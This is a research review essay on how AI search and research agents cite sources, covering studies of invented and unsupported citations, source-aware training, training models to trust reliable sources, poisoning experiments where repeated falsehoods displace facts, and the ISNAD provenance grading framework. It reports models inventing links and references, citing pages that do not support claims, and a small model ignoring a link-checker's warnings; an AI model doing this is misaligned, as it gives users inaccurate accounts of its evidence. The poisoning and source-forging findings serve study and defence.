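The crudest failure is citing a source that never existed. In an early test, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts whose original article appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to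 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 had links that led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles and expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separated invented links from links that had died. If a link didn't work, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. By this test, ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025 invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their links. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of their links didn't work, including the invented ones. The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" pages may once have existed.

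Deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that run a simple search. But there were only two agents, and Google's produced nearly three-quarters of their combined links. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler models. The difference seems to come from how a particular product is built. For four of OpenAI's search models, none of the broken links had ever been in the archive, which suggests that the models composed these addresses instead of copying them from search results.

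On a second set of questions, Rao and colleagues collected 168,021 links from three newer models, and 8.2% of them didn't work. The failure rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. They then gave the models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

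Rates are far higher when models write academic references. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that between 14% and 95% of references were invalid across 13 models, and that turning on web search had no consistent effect. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), by contrast, AI agents working on open biomedical questions invented only about 35 of 4,863 citations, or 0.7%. GLM-5.1 did much worse than the other models, inventing about 15% of its references. Most of these were clinical trial registration numbers that it gave "based on training knowledge". A model has little opportunity to invent a reference that it copies from a database record, but access to a search tool doesn't help if the model writes the reference from its weights anyway.

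Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. Screening by preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction of them. The invented references disproportionately name scholars who are already prominent, which probably makes them look more plausible. If a later reader copies one without looking it up, it appears in a second place and seems better attested.

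### Real pages that don't support the claim

A tool that tests links can confirm only that a page exists. In *OpenBioRQ*, 15.9% of the citations to real papers did not support the claim. This is more than twenty times the rate at which the agents made up references, so an audit that looked only for fake references would have found almost nothing wrong. The 15.9% figure has some error, because a model checked the citations by reading only titles and abstracts, and a paper can support a claim in its full text without mentioning it in the abstract.

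In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate in general research reports. They gave 130 questions to 14 models with web search and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts. This table shows the percentage that passed for six of the models.

| Model | Link works | Right topic | Facts supported |
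|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

A reader who clicks on a few links and skims the pages would be reassured by nearly all of these models. Newer models have since replaced them and may do better.

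The method probably makes the figures in the last column too low. A model judged whether each citation supported its claim, and uncertain cases counted as failures. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence there that had no citation. If the writer meant it to cover only the last sentence, the others count as failures. *OpenBioRQ* is more lenient because it treats partial support as a separate category rather than a failure. The true rate for research agents may therefore lie between the two audits' figures, though the audits also differ in subjects and models.

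Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two models could search. When they raised the limit from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Links kept working and pages stayed on topic. They attribute the drop to information overload, in which a model with many pages in its context mixes up which information came from which page. That is plausible, but a model that has read more also tends to write passages that combine more sources, and the rule about earlier sentences would then match more claims to the wrong page. Checking a sample by hand would show how much of the drop is real.

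Assistants that answer questions about the news have similar trouble. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union published a study in which journalists graded more than 3,000 answers. According to ASIS International, 31% of the answers had problems with their sources, such as crediting a news outlet with something false, and the figure for Gemini's answers was 72%.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) tests whether a program can check the sources of figures in papers written by AI research agents. A checker that only looked for a matching number found one for nearly every correct claim. But it also accepted 87% to 95% of the claims that a human annotator had traced to the wrong source or to none, probably because long documents contain so many numbers that a match means little. A stricter checker that scored the match's origin wrongly approved few claims but failed to confirm many correct ones.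 Both samples were small, with 69 and 60 claims.

### Whether the cited page is first-hand

A citation can pass every test so far and still lead to someone who is only repeating what others wrote. A page is first-hand for a claim if its author saw, measured or officially recorded what the claim describes. The same page can be first-hand for one claim and second-hand for another. The newspaper article about the bridge is second-hand for the opening date, which the reporter looked up, but first-hand for the state of the paintwork on the day he visited. If a model reads one of the two websites, answers 1931 and cites that site, the citation is supported and faithful, but the website's owner had no first-hand knowledge of the opening.

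The neurologist Steven Greenberg showed in 2009 how much authority a claim can gain from second-hand citations. He studied the belief that β-amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. He found 242 papers that discussed the belief, with 675 citations among them. These citations formed 220,553 different chains supporting the belief.

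The number of paths is so large because each layer of citations can multiply them. If ten reviews cite one experiment and ten later papers each cite all ten reviews, 100 paths lead from the later papers to that one experiment. Most papers in Greenberg's network had no data on the question. Of the early laboratory studies, four supported the belief and six weakened or contradicted it, but the four received 94% of the citations. Some papers cited others that contained nothing about the belief. Some cited a hypothesis, which later papers then cited as fact. The same distortions appeared in applications for government research grants.

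Checking whether each citation supports its claim would expose the papers that said nothing on the subject and the hypothesis that came to be presented as fact. It would not catch a review that accurately repeats an earlier review. It would also miss the six neglected studies, because nobody cites them.

In a circular citation, the trail of sources leads back to where it started. In 2008 an American student added a joke to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, saying that people also called it the "Brazilian aardvark", though nobody did. British newspapers and a book from a university press repeated the name, and Wikipedia's article later cited one of the newspapers as its source, as Eric Randall reported in *The New Yorker* in 2014. By then the claim was partly true, because people had started using the name.

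Someone who checks the newspaper will find the name there, so the citation supports the claim. A reader can detect the loop only by comparing dates. Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles, so a reader can see that the name was in the encyclopedia before it was in the newspaper. Historians use the same method to detect feedback in oral tradition. The method works less well on ordinary websites, which seldom keep their old versions. A newspaper article that appeared after the encyclopedia's entry may still have some value as evidence, since the journalist may have asked a zoologist.

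### Following a claim to its first source

Finding out whether a page is first-hand requires tracing the claim backward. Yi Zhang, Zachary Ives and Dan Roth made an early attempt to automate this in *"Who said it, and Why?"* (2020). They defined a provenance graph, which shows the sources a claim may have come from and how the claim changed between them. Their program built the graph by extracting who said what from each document, then connecting the statements using textual entailment, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They reported initial success on two datasets and found that the graph helped to verify claims.

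Entailment can show that two statements match but not which came first. If two pages both say "The bridge opened in 1931", each statement follows from the other, regardless of which page copied it. The program needs dates to tell which is older, and *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) explains why they are hard to get. Many pages give only the date of their last edit. People copy and paraphrase statements without saying where they found them. Search engines often rank recent pages higher, which makes the oldest page harder to find.

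Claims in scientific papers should be easier to trace, because papers have to cite their sources. *SurveyGen-I* (2025) describes a system that writes surveys of research. When the system retrieves a passage that contains a citation, a language model assesses whether the citation points to an original contribution worth tracing. If so, the system looks for the paper that introduced the idea and adds its abstract to the context, so that the survey doesn't rely on a secondhand description. This could still go wrong in a field like the one Greenberg studied, because the citation might lead to another review, and an abstract seldom shows whether a claim was a finding or a guess.

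Until recently, models struggled to trace a claim back even one step. The benchmark CiteME tests whether a model can identify the work cited in a passage from a paper when the reference is removed. Onweller and colleagues note that language models at first identified only 4% to 18% of these works, and that CiteGuard, a later system that searches for the paper and checks it, reached 68%. The Tow Center ran a similar test with excerpts from news articles. Its researchers found that some tools identified an article but linked to a copy of it. For three of ten Texas Tribune articles, Perplexity Pro cited copies republished on other sites, although Perplexity had a partnership with the Tribune.

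A republished article keeps the original wording, but research agents more often have to choose between a record and someone's account of it, such as a company's financial filing and a blog post about the filing. *DUET* (2026), which develops an answering agent and a grading agent together, instructs the answering agent to prefer primary sources, such as the filing. The agent may use a secondary source only if it can't retrieve a primary one, and then has to name the source and treat it with less confidence. It may write "confirmed" only of figures it has read in the primary text, much as a careful hadith transmitter kept "I heard" for what he had heard himself. For other figures, it has to write "reported by" and the name of the source.

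It is less clear how often agents follow such rules. The large audits by Onweller and colleagues and by Rao and colleagues did not grade whether pages were first-hand. Rao and colleagues do report that 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, compared with less than 1% for the other two models on the same questions. A Reddit post can be first-hand, as when a nurse describes her own shift, but a post cited in answer to experts' questions about medicine or law will usually be a second-hand summary.

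An agent can't always cite a primary source, because some facts have no public one. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) grades the evidence its creators collected for its 100 research tasks. It classifies 61% of their sources as primary, 24% as published research, industry data or official statistics with a stated method, and the other 15% as weaker. An agent that cited primary sources 61% of the time on these tasks would therefore be doing about as well as the benchmark's creators.

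A fair test would use questions for which both a first-hand page and its copies are known to be available. For the bridge, the search results would include the town record, the newspaper article, the encyclopedia and both websites. An agent that cites the encyclopedia for 1931 would pass a test of support, and also a test of faithfulness if it had read the entry. It would fail this test unless it also opened the town record.

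## Training models to remember and weigh their sources

Influence functions and citation tests examine a model without changing it. Researchers have also tried to train models to name the training source of a fact without looking it up, an ability called source memory, or to give some sources more weight than others.

### How people keep a fact and lose its source

In 1993 the psychologists Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out a theory of source monitoring, their term for how people work out where a memory came from. They argued that a memory rarely comes with a label naming its source, so people infer the source from the memory's features, such as how much of it they can picture, what time and place they associate with it, and whether they remember having to think. This usually works, but someone who has vividly imagined the opening of a bridge may later believe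 she saw a photograph of it.

People often remember information after forgetting where it came from. In a 1989 experiment, Larry Jacoby and colleagues had people read a list of names that weren't famous. A day later, the readers were more likely to judge those names famous than equally obscure names they had not seen, because the listed names felt familiar and the readers had forgotten why.

In a related result, language models mostly stopped repeating a false number but still gave answers that were too high. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) reports on models trained on Facebook posts that falsely counted 183 charges for deliberately lit fires, when the true count was 24. As training went on, the answer 183 fell from 22 of 48 replies to 3. But when the researchers checked whether each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100, the number of wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to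 86. Models trained on neutral text also drifted upward and got 68 wrong, so the posts explain only part of this.

### Telling a memory from a good guess

When a model cites the county newspaper as its source for a bridge's date, the citation may come from an article in its training data or from a guess based on what newspapers usually report. To find out which, researchers could invent several hundred bridges and two newspapers, the Gazette and the Herald. They would train one copy of a model on articles in which each paper reports on half the bridges, and a second copy on the same articles with the papers' names swapped. Then they would ask both copies which paper reported on each bridge.

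A model that remembers the source will change its answer with the swap, whereas a guess can depend only on the bridge, so a model that guesses will tend to name the same paper in both copies and be right in one of them. If a model remembers a share *m* of the sources and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *m* + (1 − *m*)/2, so *m* is twice the accuracy minus one. An accuracy of 70% would mean it remembers 40%. The test should also include questions about bridges that neither paper reported, because a model with source memory ought to be able to answer that neither did.

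Some evidence suggests that training leaves the sort of trace this would require. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a model with about a billion weights on six similar sets of facts, one after another. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could tell early facts from late ones about 90% of the time. With further fine-tuning, the model could report the stage at which it had learned about something with about 80% accuracy. Differences in the model's confidence did not seem to explain this.

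The trace resembles people's sense of when a remembered event happened. It would reveal the source only if each source's documents appeared together in training, but developers normally shuffle them.

### A label on every document

Khalifa and colleagues tried to give a model source memory directly, in a procedure they call source-aware training.

1. They wrote 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about two to four invented people. Every fact appeared in only one document.
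2. They gave each document an identifier made from the first three letters of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".
3. They continued the pretraining of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on the documents with the identifiers inserted.
4. They fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents. Each example gave the answer and then the identifier.
5. They asked it about the other half, and allowed it to produce only identifiers that existed.

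The results depended on where the identifier went. When it followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those. When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or the end, the model could hardly cite. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model then connected the identifier with the document as a whole, while the questions were about single facts. A single identifier at the end worked if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier, but this makes every answer longer.

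The model also had to see each document several times with its sentences in different orders. Repeating the facts in other documents improved its answers but not its citations. Documents with more facts were harder to cite. Putting an identifier after every sentence lengthened the training text by about 80%. It also made the model worse at predicting ordinary English than a model trained the same way without identifiers.

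A surname in the question reveals part of the identifier, so the model could have been guessing. Khalifa and colleagues compared questions about different people with the same surname and found that the model's ten most likely identifiers rarely overlapped. This rules out one fixed guess per surname, but the model could still have been making different guesses among the identifiers containing that surname. In a better check, they used random eight-digit numbers as identifiers. The model still chose the right one 39.8% of the time, whereas a guess among 100,000 documents would almost never be right.

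### From invented biographies to real pages

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried the idea on about 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and fictional documents written after the models' original training. They used titles as identifiers. In a preliminary test, a small model matched 53.3% of scientific papers to their titles after training, but only 2.0% to numerical codes.

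Passive indexing only adds the title to the end of each passage. Active indexing adds exercises written by another model. Some have a question about the contents of a named document. Others have an answer that draws on several documents and cites a title after each statement. The exercises came to 2.75 billion tokens, seven times the original text. The table shows the percentage of correct citations from Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights.

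| Source of the questions | No indexing | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| Fictional documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 |

Putting the title after each fact had worked best on invented biographies, but with the more realistic fictional documents, only 2.5% of citations were correct. Real documents state facts in many ways and spread them over many sentences, so a question rarely matches any one sentence closely. The model did fairly well on Wikipedia without any indexing, partly because a Wikipedia article's title usually names the thing the question is about.

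Larger models also did better. On the fictional documents, active indexing brought a model with 3 billion weights to 10.5% and one with 14 billion to 30.8%. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, answered far more questions correctly than any of these models but got none of its citations right on web pages or scientific papers. The comparison is a little unfair, because Huang and colleagues could restrict their own models, but not GPT-4.1, to real titles.

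To check whether the model was guessing from the wording of titles, they ranked all 6,822 titles of the fictional documents by how closely each resembled the question and answer. Citations were correct 55.9% of the time when the true title was among the closest, and 40.0% of the time when hundreds of other titles were closer. A title's wording therefore helps, but most of the accuracy seems to come from memory.

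A model can also store a document's title without being able to name it as the source of an answer. After extra rounds of passive indexing, the 7-billion model could name the title of 74.6% of the fictional documents when it saw the full text. Given only a question and its own answer, it named the correct title 6.0% of the time. With active indexing, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%. People, too, find it easier to recognize a page they have read than to recall which page a fact was on.

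The longest training run took 320 hours of processor time on high-end chips, compared with 43 for passive indexing. Training on the fictional documents alone lowered the model's score on a trivia test from 56.0% to 50.5%. Training on the same documents without titles lowered it to 50.8%, so the narrow training caused the forgetting, not the titles.

Source memory could serve as a backup for search. When most of the search results were poor, a model working from memory correctly answered 31.9% of questions about the fictional documents, compared with 19.8% for a model that relied on the results. With good results, the model that relied on them answered 62.2% correctly.

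In both projects, the model learns whatever label the developers attach. If they train it on the four documents that date the bridge to 1931, it might name any of them as its source, because nothing in the procedure favors the newspaper over its copies. Khalifa and colleagues avoided this problem by putting each fact in a single document. If they had attached wrong identifiers, the model would presumably have learned those just as well.

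### The address before the text

Other researchers put the source in front of the text to make pretraining more efficient, rather than to get citations. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested this method, called metadata conditioning, on models with between 600 million and 8 billion weights. For the first 90% of pretraining, each document began with the address of its website. The model could use the address to predict the text but wasn't trained to predict the address itself. For the last 10%, the researchers left the addresses out.

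A model with 1.6 billion weights trained with addresses on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for one trained without them. Ordinary training took 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. The final phase without addresses was essential, because a model that saw addresses throughout training fell to 50.3% when tested without them. Each experiment was run only once.

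When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, the benefit was the same. The model therefore needs only a label showing which documents belong together, not a recognizable name like Wikipedia, and can learn what to expect of each group from the documents themselves. Labels describing a document's topic worked about as well. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to give more weight to useful groups or may organize its knowledge better, but they did not establish which.

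*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that a model learns to predict text faster when the full web address comes first. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that other labels, such as detailed quality scores, help too, and that labels can also be placed after the text for the model to predict. The biggest gain came from detailed subject labels placed after the text.

A model can learn to use a source's identifier without learning to supply it. Khalifa and colleagues' model could hardly cite its sources when the identifier came before the text in training documents. This fits the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

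The address does affect how the model behaves, though. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia website before questions testing common sense, their model got 60.9% right. It got 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Invented addresses also helped if they sounded suitable. A forger could exploit this, because the model can't check whether a text came from the site named at the top.

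### Learning which source to believe

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model takes in new statements more readily from a source that has been right before. They used facts about 4,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with meaningless aliases. Each "definition" linked an alias to a person, as in "xyz is Cleopatra", and began with one of two tags, random strings that each represented a source.

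In the first stage, they fine-tuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion weights, on definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the good tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the bad tag never did. For example, if a definition with the good tag identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen.

The second stage trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, with no questions, so the tags were the only clue to whether a definition was reliable. Afterward, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the good tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions with different random strings. It first became noticeable at about a billion weights and grew with model size.

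The gap between the two tags was wider when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. On this test, however, a third tag that the model had never seen did better than the good one. The researchers could not explain this result, but it suggests that the model had learned to distrust the bad tag more than it had learned to trust the good one.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations for the main effect. One is that, after the first stage, the gradient from a definition with the good tag pushes the weights in a direction more like that of the matching questions and answers, so learning the definition also improves the answers. They measured this and found the expected difference between the tags, even for aliases the model had not yet trained on, but they don't know what causes it. They suspected a known tendency of training with small batches. Larger batches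 did weaken the effect, but they also made the model perform worse in general.

The other explanation is that the model stores the two kinds of definition differently and learns to retrieve mainly the good kind. If the model looked up an alias's tag when answering, a classifier should be able to find the tag in the model's internal activity. The classifier failed with the standard word order, but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The model therefore probably does not check where a definition came from, though it may still retrieve only from wherever it stores good definitions.

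If so, the model can weigh a source without remembering it. The tag affects how much of a statement the model absorbs, but the model may later be unable to say which tag the statement had. People do something similar when they discount a rumor on first hearing and later forget who told them.

### What repetition does during training

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that marking useful documents can help a model learn from them when the training data also contains junk. They trained small models on a mixture in which one-eighth of the text was useful biographies and the rest was junk. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the junk cut the useful knowledge a model could store by up to a factor of 20. Adding a special token to the start of every useful document reduced the loss to a factor of two, even though nobody told the models what the token meant. When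 each fact appeared 300 times and the token was included, the loss disappeared.

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a website's address and suggest adding addresses to all pretraining data, so that models can discover which sites are rich in knowledge. But their junk consisted of biographies of so many people that most of them never came up twice, and it was not false. The models had learned to favor text whose facts came up often enough to be worth storing, so they would presumably also favor a website that repeated the same falsehoods in a hundred different articles.

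Repeated falsehoods can also displace what a model already knows. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models on text about 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France. Some of the text gave a false answer, such as Marseille, in the style of news stories, encyclopedia entries or social media posts.

| Share of the text that was false | Share of answers that were false |
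|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55% |

The abstract gives the last figure for all shares from 50% upward, but the detailed results support it only for the two highest. The proportion of unclear answers changed little, so the models mostly switched from one firm answer to another rather than becoming less certain. The switch was often abrupt and came after a long stretch without change. When all the text was false, the shift became visible after only about 100,000 tokens. The models switched more easily on common, concrete facts than on specialized ones.

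The training text contained only these facts. A real model update would mix them with far more other text, so the percentages would not apply to it. The experiment also had no source with a record of being right or wrong. The obvious next step is to repeat it with a reliable and an unreliable tag, to test whether the model still discounts the unreliable source's claims after a thousand repetitions.

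### Supplying the credibility

Developers can also state a source's reliability in the prompt and train the model to take it into account. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) found that models of the time, including ChatGPT, paid little attention to credibility labels on documents. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,000 examples that paired labeled documents with answers explaining how credibility affected the conclusion. This approach leaves open who assigns the labels.

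*CrEst* (2025) describes a program that assigns credibility ratings by measuring how much each document agrees with the others in the search results. Its developers acknowledge that this can fail if most of the results are unreliable. In the bridge example, the program would probably rate the town record the least credible document.

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* uses a record of accuracy instead. The prompt states how often each source was right in past checks, and which reports are new measurements and which only relay old ones. If a source was right *c* times and wrong *w* times, its estimated reliability is

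(*c* + 1) / (*c* + *w* + 2)

A source that was right 8 times and wrong twice therefore has a reliability of 0.75, and one measurement from it multiplies the odds of a yes-or-no claim by 3. A relay leaves the odds unchanged. A second measurement from the same source that agrees with the first multiplies the odds by only 2.5, because the source may be worse than its record suggests, which would make both measurements less reliable.

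The researchers trained two models with about 4 billion weights on 4,000 groups of matched transcripts. Ordinary training taught the models the correct probability for individual transcripts. The new method also penalized them if a relay changed their answer or new evidence changed it by the wrong amount.

After ordinary training, eight relays of the same evidence typically shifted the odds by a factor of about 3, compared with about 1.1 under the new method. Another test kept a report's author and result the same and changed only whether it was a relay or a new measurement. After ordinary training, that change had only 3% to 7% of the effect it should have had. The new method raised this to nearly 80%.

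The new method made the models' probabilities less accurate when the track records and starting odds took values that were not in the training data. The models also learned only to apply a track record that somebody else had compiled, and there was no reason to doubt it.

### Accuracy, prestige and a source that goes bad

It is hard to tell whether a model favors sources for their accuracy or their prestige, because the two usually go together. Schuster and colleagues found that models favor newspapers with a larger circulation, which may be because those papers are more accurate or only because they are more prestigious. One could test this by training a model on a famous source that is right 60% of the time and an obscure one that is right 95% of the time, then checking which it favors when the two disagree about something new.

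Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags had no prior reputation, so any trust in them must have come from the training data. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it and judged definitions by whether they fit the questions and answers. When the good tag was right 95% of the time, the model learned the 5% of its definitions that contradicted the answers more readily than correct definitions with the bad tag. The good tag's overall reliability outweighed direct evidence about individual definitions.

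Ordinary pretraining teaches a model only how well a source's claims predict other text, not whether they are true. A widely copied source predicts other text well even when it is wrong. The encyclopedia's date of 1931 helps predict what the two websites say, while the town record's date of 1913 doesn't help predict any other document. The model could therefore learn to trust the encyclopedia more, for much the same reason that a simple count of documents favors it. Removing copies from the training data would reduce this bias, at least for copies that a program can recognize.

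A trusted source may also become unreliable, for instance if a newspaper changes owners or somebody buys an expired web address. A rating based on the source's track record is slow to reflect this. Under the formula above, a source that was right 95 times in 100 has a reliability of 94%. If its next 20 statements are all false, its rating falls only to 79%, and it takes 90 false statements in a row to bring it down to 50%. Giving recent checks more weight would make the rating fall faster, but a few honest mistakes would then lower it too much.

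If a transmitter's memory failed in old age, hadith critics accepted what his students had heard before the decline and set aside what they heard afterward. Doing the same with a model's weights would require knowing which facts came from the source and when the source published them. Huang and colleagues showed that models can learn to give some information about which facts came from a source. *Fresh in memory* found a trace of when a model learned a fact, but not of when the source published it. Without knowing both the source and the publication date, the developer of a model that had trusted the newspaper would have to find its articles in the training data, remove them and their copies, and train again.

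## Provenance records in chains of AI agents

Anyone who traces a claim after the fact has to infer its path from whatever evidence survives. In a system of AI agents, developers can have each agent record what it received, what it did and what it passed on, so that a reader could look up much of that path.

### A public tree of claims

Forethought's sketch of a provenance tool applies this idea to everything people read. A program would split each document into single claims, such as "the bridge opened in 1931", and label each one as new or repeated from an earlier source, and as a matter of fact or opinion. It would then follow citations backward to build a tree, and infer a likely source where the writer cited none. Another program would check for circular citations and conflicts of interest, then score each claim's reliability based on the sources behind it. The results would go into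 public databases, where people could endorse or dispute individual links.

Much of this tracing would still rely on inference, because newspapers and websites seldom publish records of where they got their facts. AI systems that retrieve documents can list what they retrieved, but tracing other AI answers would require the developer's help. Forethought suggests treating AI answers without sources as weak evidence, which would give developers a reason to build systems that record their sources.

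Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier, but expects errors to accumulate when models repeatedly process model output. Full coverage would also be expensive. The tool has many parts and makes most sense at a large scale, so its first builders would get little feedback on their design. Who cited whom is mostly a matter of fact, but people will disagree about how far to trust a source. Forethought proposes starting with parts that are useful on their own, such as a re-indexed Wikipedia or a database for retrieval systems in fields where mistakes are costly.

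### Grading every program that handles a claim

Records are easier to keep inside one organisation's system, where the developers control every step. In *Grading the Narrators*, Ali Zahid Raja describes ISNAD, a framework named after the hadith term and designed for such a system. The system is a knowledge base in which a scraper (a program that extracts text from documents) passes text to language models, which compile it into articles. Another model answers questions from the articles. ISNAD attaches to each claim the full list of its transmitters, with times and version numbers. A transmitter can be a textbook, a scraper, a human editor or a model running a particular prompt.

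Each transmitter gets a grade of reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected for each subject, because a model that is good with dates may be bad with equations. The grades change with evidence from tests, audits and human reviewers. As in hadith criticism, they cover integrity as well as precision. For a program, integrity means resisting manipulation, for instance by instructions hidden in a web page. A new version of a model starts without a grade. That rule fails if a company changes a model without changing its version name, so Raja wants regular retesting of models that other companies run.

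A chain with a missing step can be graded no higher than weak. Otherwise the chain takes the grade of its lowest-graded transmitter, with an exception for steps that generate text. If a scraper drops a sentence, nothing later in the chain can recover it, so the lowest-grade rule applies to extraction and to summaries that lose information. But a model that writes an article may correct an earlier mistake using what it learned in training, or replace a true statement with a false one. Raja lets such a model raise the chain's grade no higher than the model's own grade, and only if a separate chain supports the correction. If a scraper misreads 1913 as 1918 and the model writes 1913, the correction counts only if another chain also gives 1913. The model can always lower the chain's grade.

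A second chain can also raise a claim's grade if it starts from a different source, shares no transmitter with the first and uses no model from the same family. At least one supporting chain must reach a minimum grade, and the claim's grade can't rise above "sound", the highest grade.

These records don't cover what happened to a claim before it entered the system. If the scraper collects 1931 from the two websites in the bridge example, it logs two sources that look unrelated, because neither page mentions the encyclopedia. The misprint would pass the independence check and could gain a grade. Raja acknowledges that the framework does not address separate sources that repeat the same inherited mistake.

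### From a grade to a decision

ISNAD also checks a claim's content against what the knowledge base already contains. The claim may be consistent with it or contradict it, or the check may be inconclusive. The system then combines this result with the grade of the chain.

| Chain | Consistent | Contradiction | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: complete, every transmitter reliable | Serve | Send to human review | Serve with a caveat |
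| Good: complete, but a transmitter is ungraded or only acceptable | Serve with a caveat | Hold for review | Hold for review |
| Weak: a weak transmitter or a missing step | Hold until another chain supports it | Quarantine | Hold for review |
| Forged: a rejected transmitter | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Raja's worked example is the claim that a photon, a particle of light, has momentum *p* = *h*/*λ*, where *h* is Planck's constant and *λ* is the wavelength. The claim comes from *University Physics*, a free OpenStax textbook that is a trusted source in the system. A scraper with a good record extracts the text. One model step analyses it and another writes the article, and neither has a grade yet because the developers have just updated the model. The chain is complete but has two ungraded transmitters, so it is good rather than sound.

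The knowledge base already has a page that gives momentum as *p* = *mv*, mass times velocity, without saying when the formula applies. The content check finds a contradiction, so the system follows the table and holds the claim for review. A human reviewer sees that both formulas are right. The older page's formula applies to ordinary objects at everyday speeds, but a photon has no mass, so *mv* would wrongly give it no momentum. The reviewer adds the conditions to both pages, and the system counts the case as evidence toward the model's grade.

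The grades made little difference here, since a contradiction would have gone to a reviewer even if the chain was sound. The example also contains no false claim, and neither do the 19 contradictions that an earlier prototype found in physics textbooks, where both statements in each pair were correct in their own settings. These cases show that a program can detect a conflict, but not that the framework can stop an error.

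### A test on 20,000 textbook claims

To test that, Raja took 20,000 claims that a language model had extracted from two sets of physics textbooks. A program corrupted some of them, for example by swapping digits, flipping signs or removing the word "not". The corruption rate depended on which simulated scraper and model had handled the claim. The system audited claims from a 30% sample and tried to work out each transmitter's grade.

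| Transmitter | Claims corrupted | Grade after audits |
|---|---|---|
| New scraper | 1% | Reliable |
| Better model | 2% | Acceptable |
| Worse model | 15% | Rejected |
| Old scraper | 18% | None |

The grades were almost the same in all five subjects and all ten runs. The result for the worse model is the most informative, because that model had started without a grade. ISNAD then quarantined all 4,057 claims with a rejected transmitter in their chain (29% of those outside the audit sample), which confirms that the software follows its own rule.

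But the audits missed the old scraper, the worst transmitter. Raja explains that it handled too few claims in the sample to earn a grade in any subject. Grading by subject does carry this risk, because each additional subject leaves less evidence for each grade. But his explanation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the experiment. The program assigned scrapers to claims at random with equal probability, which should have given the old one thousands of claims to audit. If the worse model handled the 29% of claims that were quarantined, the three graded transmitters would have corrupted only about 7% of all claims. The actual figure was about 16%, so the old scraper must have handled a large share. The problem may be how the system chose claims to audit.

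The other failure was that ISNAD served hardly any claims. A system can avoid errors by serving very little, so a fair comparison needs both systems to serve the same share of claims. Raja planned to compare ISNAD with a simpler system at shares from 20% to 90%. The simpler system reached every target, with errors in 15% to 16% of what it served. ISNAD never served more than 4.8% of claims. None of those were corrupted, but the two systems couldn't be compared at any of the planned shares.

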